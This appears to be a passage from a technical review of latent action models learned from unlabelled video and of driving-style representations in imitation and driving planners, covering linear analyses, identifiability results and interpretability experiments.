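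Δ_t PSNR = PSNR(x_t, x̂_t) − PSNR(x_t, x̂′_t).

Here x_t is the real frame, x̂_t is the frame generated with inferred codes, and x̂′_t is the frame generated with random codes. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures pixel accuracy on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB), where a 10 dB increase means a tenth of the squared error. After four frames, the difference for platform games was 1.91 dB, so random codes gave about 1.5 times the squared error. This shows that the codes affect the video, but codes for background movement could produce just as large a difference.

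A test in CoinRun gives better evidence that the codes stand for actions. Bruce and colleagues used the inverse model, without retraining it, to label expert videos of the game. They trained a policy to predict these codes, then used a small set of labelled examples to map the codes to real actions. With 200 examples, the policy scored as well as one cloned from the expert's true actions. The mapping did not use the current frame, so it could succeed only if each code corresponded to much the same action throughout the game.

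### Use in robot policies and world models

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two uses of latent actions. A world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, can take them as inputs, as Genie does. A policy can instead learn to predict them as labels, as in LAPO, before learning real actions from a smaller dataset. The second use appeals to robotics researchers because recording a robot's actions usually requires a person to operate it, while unlabelled video is plentiful. LAPA extends LAPO's approach to vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's actions from camera images and written instructions.

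Latent actions can also let a policy learn from recordings of different machines. In *Imitation from Heterogeneous Demonstrations using Grounded Latent-Action World Models*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 100 demonstrations with recorded actions from a target robot arm, and 400 without action labels from a free-floating simulated gripper. In their system, GLAM, an inverse model infers a latent action code from the images, and an action encoder computes one from the arm's recorded command. On the labelled demonstrations, training pulls the inverse model's code towards the action encoder's. The inverse model then labels the gripper recordings, so the policy can learn from both sets.

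When the researchers inferred codes from an unseen gripper recording and decoded them into arm commands, the simulated arm reproduced the motion. GLAM improved task success by an average of 48% across five manipulation tasks. The method requires the labelled demonstrations to connect the codes to commands the arm can carry out.

### A linear model performs principal component analysis

Zhang and colleagues replaced the neural networks with linear ones to work out exactly what the code records. A frame is a vector o, and the next frame is

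o′ = o + q + ε.

The controllable change q equals Xa, where a is the action and the matrix X describes its effect on the picture. The term ε is the exogenous change. The inverse model computes z = Co + Do′, and the forward model predicts ô′ = Ao + Bz. Training adjusts the matrices A, B, C and D. Substituting the first equation into the other two gives the prediction error

o′ − ô′ = (I − A − BC − BD)o + (I − BD)(q + ε).

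Now assume that the change q + ε is uncorrelated with the current frame o. The average squared error is then the sum of the average squares of the two terms. The matrix A appears only in the first term and can make it zero, which leaves

L = E‖(I − BD)(q + ε)‖².

BD passes its input through a code of d numbers, so its rank is at most d. Finding the best matrix of that rank is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps the d directions in which the data vary most. The remaining error is the total variance in the discarded directions. The loss depends only on the sum q + ε, so training does not favour the action's effect over other movement.

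Suppose the driver's action changes the scene with variance 1 in one direction, and other traffic changes it, independently, with variance 4 in a perpendicular direction. A code with one number has to leave something out:

| The code records | Variance captured | Error left |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's action | 1 | 4 |
| The traffic | 4 | 1 |

The model's latent code therefore represents the traffic and contains no information about the driver. A latent traversal would still show a clear effect, because other cars would move as the code changes.

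A two-number code captures both changes and reduces the error to zero. But the loss depends only on the product BD, so any invertible mixture of the two numbers works equally well, much as in Locatello and colleagues' Theorem 1. Each number could therefore describe both the driver and the traffic.

In real video, the effects of the traffic and the driver's action are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular. If their directions are 45° apart, the best one-number code points between them but much closer to the traffic's direction, and about 14% of the code's variance comes from the driver's action.

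Zhang and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in simulations with 128-dimensional frames, eight-dimensional actions and eight further dimensions for other agents. When the other agents' effect had half the standard deviation of the action's, the code captured the action first. When it had twice the standard deviation, the code captured the other agents first, whatever the code's size. Independent noise in every pixel, as from a camera sensor, did little harm because it adds the same variance in every direction and so doesn't change their ranking.

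The analysis also explains why the method can succeed. If there is no exogenous change and the code has at least as many dimensions as the action, the code captures all the information about the action, even though training uses no action labels. A simple game in which only the player's character moves comes close to this case.

### The effect of a predictable driver

The PCA result assumes that the change is uncorrelated with the current frame, but drivers respond to what they see. If a driver always brakes when the gap ahead closes, the forward model can predict the braking from the current frame, and the code adds no information. Zhang and colleagues show that the forward model then accounts for any predictable part of the action that the code omits. In their simulations, the code contained less information about the action as the policy became more deterministic.

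This makes expert drivers who always respond in the same way a poor source of data for latent action models, even though their consistency helps behaviour cloning. A latent action model needs examples of different actions in similar situations. Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting more exploratory trajectories.

### Data augmentation, data cleaning and action labels

Even when the change is uncorrelated with the current frame, the code can contain part of that frame, because the forward model can subtract it again. The same code could then mean different things in different scenes. *Data augmentation* removes this freedom. In the linear model, it adds one random vector κ₁ to both frames that the inverse model receives, and another, κ₂, to the forward model's input and target. Neither addition alters the difference between the frames, but together they add two terms to the loss:

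E‖B(C + D)κ₁‖² + E‖(I − A)κ₂‖².

The loss is now smallest when A = I and C = −D, so z = D(o′ − o) = D(q + ε). The code no longer depends on the current frame, but it still includes exogenous change. IGOR, an earlier method, uses random crops in the same way for real images, with one crop for the inverse model and another for the forward model.

Data cleaning reduces exogenous variance by removing clips with heavy traffic or a shaking camera. Once this variance falls below the action's variance, the first principal component captures the action. Someone has to judge which movements are irrelevant.

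*Action labels* can be more precise. Zhang and colleagues add a linear layer that predicts the real action from the code, and penalise its errors on the few labelled examples with weight w. In the traffic example, a code for the action has a total loss of 4, with no penalty because it predicts the action perfectly. A code for the traffic has a loss of 1 + w, because it carries no information about the action, which has variance 1. The model therefore encodes the action instead of the traffic once w is greater than 3. A small labelled set can be enough if training weights it heavily enough. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labels for 1% of the data let the model learn the action despite strong exogenous change.

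Experiments with neural networks support this. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) tested LAPO on simulated control tasks with distracting changes in the picture. LAPO did worse than simpler methods that used only the available action labels. Using the same labels to train the latent actions raised the normalised score considerably, to 0.44.

Other researchers supply information that is easier to obtain than action labels, and *LAFP* (2026) describes several examples. CoMo gives the inverse model the difference between the frames instead of the second frame, to make copying harder. UniVLA adds written task descriptions, LAOF uses estimates of how each part of the image moves, and SkeLAM uses the robot's skeleton. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) proposes learning a compact description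 of the agent's own state together with the latent actions. The inverse and forward models both use this description, which should leave out the background and the agent's unchanging appearance. The paper reports better recovery of actions on control tasks with distractions and on six sets of real robot videos.

### Information from the next frame leaks into the code

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, extend the linear analysis by separating the scene into two parts. The *endogenous state* s is what the agent controls, such as the position of a robot's hand. The *exogenous state* ξ is everything else, such as the background, the lighting and the camera angle. A frame is a function h(s, ξ) of both, so the change between two frames splits into

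o′ − o = [h(s′, ξ) − h(s, ξ)] + [h(s′, ξ′) − h(s′, ξ)].

The first bracket is the effect of the action with the surroundings held fixed, and the second is the effect of the surroundings. Lee and colleagues prove that if the second bracket varies in every direction of the representation, every optimal linear model has a code that depends on ξ′, the new surroundings. The forward model has to reproduce those surroundings, but only the inverse model receives the frame that shows them, so the information has to pass through the code.

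They tested a trained LAPA model for this leakage on Bridge V2, a collection of real robot recordings. A companion dataset shows the same movements with a different robot edited into the picture. Call the original robot A and the replacement B. The swap test has three steps:

1. Give the inverse model the current frame with robot A and the next frame with robot B.
2. Give the resulting code to the forward model, along with the current frame showing robot A.
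3. Check which robot appears in the predicted frame.

The prediction resembled robot B, but it would have shown robot A if the code contained only the movement. Its accuracy against the next frame with robot A was 7.3 dB lower than in ordinary reconstruction, which means more than five times the squared error. Its accuracy against the next frame with robot B was only 1.9 dB lower than when every input showed robot B.

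The test uses an artificial pair of frames, since a robot's body doesn't change during a movement. It shows that the code can contain information about a robot's appearance, but not how much it contains for ordinary pairs. A simulation with the linear model partly answers that question. As the surroundings changed more often, the codes depended more on ξ′ and predicted the actions less accurately.

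A related test gave a more encouraging result for the video world model in *ShadowDancer* (2026), which receives a latent action and a separate input for appearance. Replacing the latent action, or shuffling it in time, greatly reduced accuracy in four of the five groups of videos tested. Reducing the appearance input to a quarter of its resolution made little difference. In those four groups, the latent action carried most of the information about movement, although the test does not rule out that it also carried exogenous change.

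### Three remedies and their results

Lee and colleagues analyse three ways to reduce the leakage. The first is to choose an image encoder that responds weakly to the surroundings. The average size of the exogenous change is

E‖ε‖² = P(ξ′ ≠ ξ) · E[‖h(s′, ξ′) − h(s′, ξ)‖² | ξ′ ≠ ξ],

that is, how often the surroundings change, multiplied by how strongly the encoder responds when they do. (The formula applies at each fixed s′.) Suppose the surroundings change in one pair of frames out of ten, and each change has a squared size of 40. The average is then 4, as in the traffic example. An encoder that responded a third as strongly would reduce it to 0.44, below the action's variance of 1, provided that it still responded fully to the action. Lee and colleagues found that a model using DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on images without labels, paid more attention to the objects being handled than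 one trained on raw pixels.

*Cross-reconstruction* requires two recordings of the same movement in different surroundings. The model infers the code from one recording and uses it to predict the next frame of the other. Suppose two drivers make the same manoeuvre in unrelated traffic. A code for the first driver's traffic does not help predict the second driver's, so the error is at best 5, whereas a code for the shared action reduces it to 4. Lee and colleagues show that, after suitable rescaling, optimising this objective performs canonical correlation analysis, which finds the changes that two sets of data have in common. MVP-LAM, an earlier method, uses recordings of the same scene from several cameras. This can remove the effect of viewpoint, but probably not the effect of traffic that every camera films.

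The third remedy trains the code to predict something that barely depends on the surroundings, such as the real action. Lee and colleagues prove that the more accurate the prediction and the less its target depends on the surroundings, the more consistent the codes must be. They also suggest *optical flow* as a target. It is an estimate of how each part of the image moves, and it needs no human labels. It should help when colour or lighting changes, but passing cars also produce optical flow.

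To compare the remedies, Lee and colleagues trained LAPA's latent action model from scratch on Bridge V2, with five random seeds for each version. The first column gives the share of the variance in the hand's movement that a linear prediction from the code failed to explain. The second gives the swap test result, where a positive number means the prediction looked more like the swapped robot than the original.

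| Training | Unexplained movement | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.42 | +0.69 dB |
| With DINOv2 encoder | 0.32 | −3.36 dB |
| With cross-reconstruction | 0.36 | −3.18 dB |
| With action labels | 0.12 | −3.95 dB |

All three remedies largely prevented the leakage, but only action labels greatly improved the recovery of movement. The comparison somewhat favours the model trained with labels, because it had learned to predict the same actions that the test scored. But the results for the other two suggest that a code can be free of leaked appearance and still miss much of the action. The table covers only the hand's change of position, because none of the models predicted its rotation or the gripper's opening better than a constant guess.

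The remedies also improved control, raising the policy's normalised return from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18 on a simulated running "cheetah" with shifting colours and camera angles. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs apply only to linear models. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video models by Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), still lists learning control from unlabelled video as an open challenge.

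### Lachapelle's conditions for recovering actions

PCA describes what a linear model prefers to record. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, asks when LAPO's objective can have only the right solution, even with nonlinear networks. There are finitely many actions, and the next frame x′ = g(x, a) depends only on the current frame x and the action a. A good code should meet three requirements:

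- **Determinism:** the same frame and action always give the same code.
- **Disentanglement:** the code depends on the action and not on the frame. It must not mean "left" in one scene and "right" in another.
- **Informativeness:** different actions have different codes.

Lachapelle adds a penalty to LAPO's reconstruction error:

E‖x′ − ĝ(x, â)‖² + β H(q̂(· | x, x′)).

Here ĝ is the forward model, â is a discrete code, and q̂ is the inverse model's probability distribution over codes. The entropy H is zero when the inverse model assigns all probability to one code, and β is the weight of the penalty. The codebook must have at least as many entries as there are actions, and the outputs of both models must change continuously with the frames.

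The theorem uses four assumptions about the data:

1. The effect of each action changes continuously with the current frame.
2. Two different actions never lead from the same frame to the same next frame.
3. The frames in which a given action occurs form one connected region.
4. Any two actions have at least some frames in common in which both can occur.

With unlimited data, assumptions 1 and 2 guarantee determinism, adding assumption 3 guarantees disentanglement, and all four guarantee informativeness. The actions are then identifiable up to renaming.

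Disentanglement follows because the codes are discrete. At the optimum, the probability of each code is either 0 or 1. A continuous function cannot move from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between, so an action's code cannot change within a connected region. This also helps explain why discrete codes work well in practice. Informativeness follows because, when two actions possible in the same frame lead to different results, the forward model can predict both results only if the actions have different codes.

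Overtaking shows how the last two assumptions can fail. If left passes occur only on motorways and in car parks, and never in intermediate settings, the same code could mean "left" on the motorway and "right" in the car park. If drivers pass on the left only on motorways and on the right only in towns, the forward model can predict the side from the road, so one code is enough for both. A fully deterministic expert causes this second problem in every frame, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' analysis of predictable policies.

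The theorem does not contradict Theorem 1, because it relies on specific assumptions about actions and their effects. The most restrictive assumption is that the current frame and the action completely determine the next frame. Unpredictable traffic violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the case in which a code captures the traffic instead of the driver's actions.

### Why one demonstrator is not enough

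Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, allows the environment to be random. A television whose channel keeps changing, for example, looks the same on video whether the set is broken or someone out of frame is using a remote control.

Suppose the next channel is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and that the unseen viewer chooses equally often between two actions, A and B. At least three explanations fit:

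| Explanation | Channel 1 after A | Channel 1 after B | Channel 1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer decides | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The viewer has some influence | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| The television changes by itself | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Schur uses the first two rows to prove that data from a single demonstrator are not, in general, enough to identify the actions. More video of the same viewer would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

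The position improves if the recordings come from several people and we know who produced each one. Write e for the demonstrator, o for the current observation and o′ for the next. Then

p(o′ | o, e) = Σ_a p(o′ | o, a) π_e(a | o).

Each viewer has their own policy π_e, but actions have the same effects, p(o′ | o, a), for everyone. If a viewer's identity affects the television only through their actions, any difference between viewers in how often the channel changes must come from those actions. If the channel changes equally often for all viewers, the television itself is a natural explanation.

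Even when the demonstrators are known, several explanations are possible. Suppose the channel changes 90% of the time for one viewer and 20% for another. This fits any pair of actions where one changes the channel at least 90% of the time and the other at most 20%. Schur chooses the explanation in which the actions' effects span the smallest volume, here exactly 90% and 20%. That is correct if the first viewer always presses the button and the second never does, which means that some presses fail and the channel sometimes changes by itself. If both viewers sometimes press it, the true effects are further apart.

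The policies must therefore differ enough, a condition that Schur calls "sufficiently scattered". With only two actions, this requires one demonstrator who always takes the first action in a given situation and another who always takes the second. With three or more, every demonstrator may mix actions, but the mixtures must be spread widely across the range of possible mixtures. There must also be at least as many demonstrators as actions, the number of actions must be known, and no action's effect may be a weighted combination of the others'.

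Under these conditions, Schur proves that the effects of the actions and each person's policy are identifiable up to renaming. The names could still differ from one situation to the next. But if the effects change continuously with the situation, the situations form one connected space, and no two actions ever have the same effect, a single renaming applies everywhere. A few labelled actions then determine which name belongs to which action.

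This approach could in principle separate a driver's actions from the traffic, even if the traffic changes the picture more than the actions do. It treats traffic that behaves the same way for every driver as a shared effect and uses only differences between drivers as evidence of actions. But the drivers must face comparable conditions. If one drives at rush hour and another at night, and the current observation does not show the difference, the method could mistake a difference in traffic for a difference in actions. The 80 overtaking recordings come from one person, so this method could not recover the actions from those recordings without the steering and pedal data. Schur proposes a way to train neural networks on this principle but reports no experiments.

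## Style and intention in imitation and driving policies, 2019–2026

A latent action describes the change between two video frames, but driving models usually plan further ahead. They take camera images, the car's recent motion and often a route command such as "turn left", and produce a trajectory several seconds long. The overtaking problem reappears because one scene can have several good trajectories whose average leads into another car.

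### Several futures from one scene

A planner can avoid averaging different maneuvers by choosing from a list of candidate trajectories. Some models score a fixed set of trajectories, called anchors, obtained by clustering recorded driving. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a planner that makes 50 new proposals for each scene and a scorer that picks one. Training corrects only the five proposals closest to the recorded trajectory, so a recorded pass on the left does not change the proposals on the right, and the planner can keep both.

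A *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE) is a VAE for trajectories whose encoder and decoder also receive the scene. While the car is driving, the encoder has no recorded trajectory to encode, so another network, the prior, produces the code z from the scene alone.

*Diffusion* and *flow-matching* models turn random numbers into a trajectory over a series of small steps, and different random numbers can lead to different manoeuvres. *PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the planner DiffusionDrive uses diffusion to refine each of a set of anchors. It also notes that such anchors come from pooled demonstrations and provide no separate input for style.

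### How a model loses a mode

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, work out what determines whether these models keep several modes. For a scene s and an action or trajectory a, a CVAE minimises

E[−log π(a | z, s)] + β E[KL(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | s))],

where π is the decoder, q the encoder, p the prior and β the weight of the penalty. The average penalty is a sum:

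E[KL(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | s))] = I(a; z | s) + E[KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z | s))].

Here q(z | s) is the encoder's distribution averaged over the expert's actions in scene s, and I(a; z | s) is the information the code adds about the action once the scene is known. A CVAE penalises the information between code and output that InfoGAN rewards.

A CVAE can always bring the penalty to zero by ignoring the code, which leaves a loss of L⁰. A model that uses the code improves on this only if its total loss is below L⁰, so the code can carry at most L⁰/β of information, provided that the reconstruction term is never negative. If left and right passes are equally common and L⁰ is 1, then with β = 10 the code can carry at most 0.1 nats, enough to identify the side correctly about 72% of the time. Identifying it correctly 90% of the time takes 0.37 nats, which requires a β below 2.7. Datres and colleagues note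 that ACT, a robot policy built on a CVAE, has a default β of 10, and conclude that this setting probably produces only one mode.

A low β does not guarantee success. Several of their models below the threshold still failed to recover the modes.

Diffusion and flow models have no such penalty, but smoothness can cause them to lose modes or produce bad compromises between them. Suppose a random number drawn from a standard bell curve sets how far the car moves sideways, and the model passes the car ahead equally often on each side. Any position within 2 metres of the middle of the lane ends in a collision. If the position changes by at most 4 metres per unit of the random number, at least 38% of the samples collide. At 40 metres per unit, this can fall to 4%. The model therefore has to switch very steeply between the two manoeuvres to keep collisions rare. Datres and colleagues prove that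 a smooth model can give substantial probability to only a limited number of well-separated modes.

They measured this with a flow model on simulated navigation tasks with known modes. The table gives steepness relative to the distance between modes. The next column gives the share of invalid trajectories found when moving between the random inputs for two modes.

| Task | Modes | Steepness | Invalid trajectories between modes | Success |
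|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | almost none | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | almost none | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 55% | 41% |

The model produced all 16 modes in Radial and 15 of 16 in Corridor, but failed more than half the time on both. A policy that gives only one answer per scene failed every time on all four tasks.

Common test data may contain fewer choices than researchers assume. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes, or distinct ways of acting, per situation in five simulated robot benchmarks and got averages between 1.0 and 1.2. Policies that give a single answer per situation remained competitive on these benchmarks. On a real robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways, the estimate rose to 2.3 for the longer of two planning horizons, and the single-answer policy never succeeded. However, a model that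 used only one of the two grasps succeeded 85% of the time, so a high success rate does not show that a policy has kept both modes.

*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the trajectories of many planning models in the same real traffic scenes. Among scenes with enough trajectories to judge, 7.4% had two distinct sideways options and 13.9% had two along the road.

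Keeping the modes does not make them interpretable. A CVAE's objective, like an ordinary VAE's, does not determine which factor each dimension of the code represents. The random numbers in a diffusion model resemble InfoGAN's noise z more than its code c. An anchor's shape is at least visible, but it does not show the reason for the manoeuvre. *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves into the left lane. The driver may be about to turn left, or may be going straight on and driving aggressively. The two trajectories can be identical over a few seconds.

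### Where a style code comes from

Qiu and colleagues infer a driver's style from the car's recent motion, much as Burn-InfoGAIL did. A recurrent network turns the latest positions, headings, speeds and accelerations into a code of 64 numbers. The code alters a map of obstacles, off-road areas and preferred lanes, which then guides the planner. The network learns this code as part of learning to plan, without style labels. But speed and acceleration depend on the traffic as well as the driver, so the code may describe the situation instead. In another version of the system, the designers define style themselves, using a fixed formula that calculates two aggressiveness scores, one along the road and one across it.

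Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, try to separate how someone acts from the situations they are in. They treat each driver as a function from states to actions. All drivers share one network, and each training episode has its own code of 64 numbers, which changes how the network responds to a state. For a new episode, the method freezes the network and adjusts only the code, over 40 steps, to match the network's actions to the recorded ones. Two drivers who pass through the same states but respond differently should therefore get different codes.

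Training uses no driver labels, although it assumes that each episode has a single, unchanging driver. A linear classifier then predicts the driver from the code. For Formula 1, the researchers held out the Monaco Grand Prix to test whether the codes would still identify drivers on a different track. The classifier was right 19% of the time, compared with 15% for the next best of the seven methods and 5% for guessing among the 20 drivers. The codes apparently contain some information about the driver that carries over between tracks, but not enough to identify most drivers. On chess games, four of the other six methods identified players more accurately.

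Identity labels make the problem easier. For *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 people repeatedly driving the same one-kilometre routes in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They describe a person's style by the ten measurements that vary most between people. They train a network to calculate these measurements from a trajectory, then fine-tune the last part of a planner until its trajectories have measurements close to one person's.

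Dong and colleagues compare driving styles using a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of measurements have the same distribution. It averaged 0.94 between drives by the same person and 0.68 between drives by different people, so individuals were consistent and distinguishable. The personalised planners scored 0.680 against their own drivers, up from 0.665 before the adjustment. If these scores are comparable, a personalised planner resembled its driver about as closely as another person did. In a separate study with 50 participants, 76% preferred the personalised planner on one route and 72% on another, so people may notice differences that barely change the score.

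Other researchers label styles by category. StyleDrive, a dataset of real driving, uses "aggressive", "normal" and "conservative". Zheng and colleagues found that these labels mostly follow speed, so a car waiting at a red light may be labelled "conservative" whoever is driving it. In 77.5% of the "conservative" scenes the car was moving at less than 2 m/s, and the median speed was 0.45 m/s. The labels explained 0.6% of the variance in peak acceleration, whereas grouping the same scenes by speed explained nearly 40%.

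A designer can also set a style through reward weights. Drive My Way, by Qiu and colleagues, gives a policy a learned code for each user, then applies reinforcement learning with separate weights for safety, comfort and efficiency. Raising the comfort weight should reduce hard braking, but the designer has to choose these factors in advance.

| Source of the style | Example | Information about style that people supply | Unsupervised |
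|---|---|---|---|
| Recent motion | Qiu and colleagues, 64-number code | none | yes |
| A whole episode | Kang and Narasimhan | none, but one driver per episode | yes |
| Known individuals | Dong and colleagues | who drove each recording | no |
| Reward weights | Drive My Way | the weights and the users' data | no |
| Categories | StyleDrive | a label for each scene | no |

### How much of driving depends on the driver

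Zheng and colleagues treat each trained planner as a driver with its own style. They compare 16 "drivers", made up of the pooled human recordings and 15 planning models, including their own. For each measurement, they calculate the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the drivers' averages. A share of 1 would mean that each driver's value never changed from scene to scene, and a share of 0 would mean that all the drivers had the same average.

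| Measurement | Share of variance due to driver |
|---|---|
| Sideways (lateral) jerk | 0.46 |
| Jerk along the road | 0.45 |
| Peak braking | 0.29 |
| Peak acceleration | 0.28 |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.17 |
| Average speed | 0.005 |
| Average of the six | 0.27 |

(Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lack of smoothness.)

Average speed depended almost entirely on the road and traffic, so it was a poor sign of style in these scenes. Jerk was a much better sign. All the human drivers count as one, so the figures don't measure how much people differ. Planning models may also differ in jerk for technical reasons, such as how each one turns its output into a smooth path. Repeated drives by the same people on the same routes, like those Dong and colleagues recorded, would be better data for measuring human style.

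Zheng and colleagues then transferred the styles of six existing planners to a single model. For each planner, they trained a small set of extra weights to imitate its trajectories and recorded how these weights changed the model's internal representation of the scene. They then added a fraction α of that change to the representation, where α sets how closely the model drives like the planner. The method is supervised because the researchers know which planner produced each trajectory.

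They measured the effect with an assertiveness score based on acceleration, braking and jerk, where 0 matches the human recordings. As α went from 0 to 1, the score rose steadily from 0.47 to 3.24 for the most aggressive planner, DiffusionDriveV2, and fell from 0.47 to 0.05 for the gentler GTRS. A mixture of 60% DiffusionDriveV2 and 40% GTRS scored 2.66, higher than the weighted average of their two scores, which is about 1.96.

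The transfer also failed to reproduce part of each style. All six original planners left more room around other road users than the human drivers did, but all six copies left less. The copies appeared faithful when judged only by acceleration and jerk.

### Separating intention from style by design

Wei and colleagues resolve the ambiguous lane change by deciding in advance what counts as intention. They calculate where the car would go if it were alone on the road:

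1. Choose the lane that best fits the car's position and heading and is compatible with the route command.
2. Follow the connected lanes along the route.
3. Join the car's present position to the centre of the lane with a smooth curve.
4. Set the speed from the car's current speed, the speed limit, the traffic rules and the bends ahead.

The result is the nominal trajectory, τ^N, which one network learns to predict. A diffusion model learns the difference between the expert's trajectory and the predicted nominal trajectory, δ = τ − τ^N. To plan, the system samples several differences, adds each to the nominal trajectory and picks the best of the resulting trajectories.

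In this scheme, the nominal trajectory is the intention and the difference from it is the style. This rests on a stated assumption that the route, the map and the car's own state determine the intention, while other road users affect only how the driver carries it out. A lane change that the route requires therefore counts as intention, while one made to pass a slow car counts as style. Because the definition fixes this division for every recording, the model does not have to learn it from data.

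It also makes style a very broad category. Braking for a pedestrian counts as style, although almost every driver would do it. In the 80 overtaking recordings, the nominal trajectory would presumably run straight through the slower car. The difference would have to contain the side of passing, the speed and the timing of the manoeuvre, and knowing the intention would not be enough to separate those three.

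The division helps with planning. In scenes where the expert departed most from the nominal trajectory, the system scored 82.3 on the benchmark's driving measure, compared with 73.7 for DiffusionDrive. The evidence that the differences form readable styles is weaker. It is a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional data on a plane so that similar items lie close together. The differences form compact groups in the plot, while DiffusionDrive's trajectories are more spread out. But the plot's colours come from clustering the system's own output, so they cannot show whether the groups correspond to following, yielding and overtaking. Checking that would require labelling a sample of the scenes by hand.

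### Sparse features in driving models

Researchers can also look for factors in a finished driving model by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its internal activations. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, used an SAE to compare two planners, one built on a vision-language model and the other on an image-only network. The SAE describes each planner's activations with 64 features meant to be common to both planners and 16 specific to that planner.

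Just before the planners chose an action, the shared features from one planner explained 55% or 76% of the variance in the other's activations, depending on which planner's features were used. When the researchers shuffled the scenes so that they no longer matched, the similarity between the original activations fell almost to zero. They describe the sparse autoencoder (SAE) result as a diagnostic, not as causal evidence. The internal features were also little help in predicting which planner would do better in a given scene. Using them to choose between the two plans raised the driving score from 90.80 to 90.96, while always choosing the better plan would have given 93.58.

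Gagvani and colleagues study a single planner and test its features by changing the input image and the features themselves. The planner receives one front camera image, the car's motion over the last four seconds, and a route command of "straight", "left" or "right". The command and past motion set the starting value of the query, a vector of 384 numbers. Four processing blocks then add information from the image. All 50 proposed trajectories come from the final query, so anything that influences them has to pass through it. They train an SAE on this query, with 384 features of which at most 24 are active at a time.

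They grouped the features by when they were active:

1. Discard features active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of the 106,360 validation scenes. This left 258.
2. Link two features if they tend to be active in the same scenes, with a correlation of at least 0.35.
3. Treat each connected group of three or more features as a cluster.

This produced four clusters. To interpret them, the researchers looked at the 50 scenes that activated each cluster most strongly.

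| Features in cluster | Route command in all 50 scenes | Average speed, in standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | straight | −1.04 |
| 34 | straight | +0.98 |
| 36 | left | −1.07 |
| 27 | right | −1.04 |

The other 97 features belonged to no cluster. A different clustering method put 94.3% of the clustered features in the same groups. The threshold matters more, since at 0.20 nearly all the features merge into one cluster. The SAE was also trained with only one random seed, and Paulo and Belrose's result for a large language-model SAE suggests that retraining could produce many different features.

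The researchers then assigned every scene to its most active cluster and gave each cluster the route command most common among its scenes. This recovered the command in 98.3% of scenes, with accuracies of 99.8% for "straight", 92.9% for "left" and 86.4% for "right". These figures imply that the command was "straight" in roughly 77% to 90% of scenes, so always guessing "straight" would be correct that often. The average of the three accuracies, 93.0%, is a fairer summary because it gives each command equal weight.

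A more serious limitation is that the route command is an input to the planner. Recovering it from the final query therefore shows that the planner has kept the command and that different features are active for different commands, but not that the planner or the SAE discovered where the driver wanted to go. The same applies to speed, which the planner receives as part of the car's past motion. Repeating the analysis on a planner with random weights would show how much of the grouping depends on training, since the command might be recoverable there too.

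Gagvani and colleagues recognised that the features might simply repeat these inputs, and ran a control. They took 9,000 images and ran the planner on each with all three commands and with two past motions, one for a stationary car and one for a car travelling steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variance of the features among the inputs:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
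| Route command | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Command and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with command, motion or both | 18.5% |

A combined effect occurs when, for example, the command "left" changes the features more at a junction than on a motorway. The image contributes 14.3% of the variance directly and 18.5% through combined effects, so the features do not merely copy the command and motion. But the command and motion account for 67% of the variance without the image. The exact shares depend on the chosen inputs, some of which would rarely occur together, such as an open motorway and a stationary car.

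### Editing images and steering features

The researchers edited the camera image, leaving the command and past motion unchanged, to find out which parts of a scene the features respond to. An object detector listed what was in the scene, a vision-language model proposed a suitable edit, and an image-editing model made it. Of 1,000 scenes, 615 received an edit. The most common edits were turning a green light red (193 scenes), adding a pedestrian (145), turning a red light green (95) and adding a stop sign (46).

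In one example, changing a green light to red strongly altered a few features and changed the plan from driving forward to stopping. Inserting a stop sign elsewhere altered different features and shortened the planned path. Only the image had changed, so the edits must have caused the changes in the features. Inspecting the scenes that activate a feature cannot establish this, since scenes with red lights also tend to contain slow cars, junctions and queues.

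An edit may still change more than its label describes. In one failed case, the editing model added an oddly placed stop sign, distorted the scene and removed some parked cars. In another, it put a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path. A useful control would be to make an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as a shop front, and check whether the same features respond.

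*Steering* tests the other half of the chain, from feature to plan. For each feature, the researchers took the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, raised that feature by up to twice its typical variation, rebuilt the query and ran the planner from there. Raising feature 137 increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations on average, and the response was consistent in every scene. Feature 326 moved the end of the path sideways by 0.4 standard deviations, and 85% of its measured effect was on that property. Control over the path's curvature was less reliable, with the best feature behaving consistently in only 64% of scenes.

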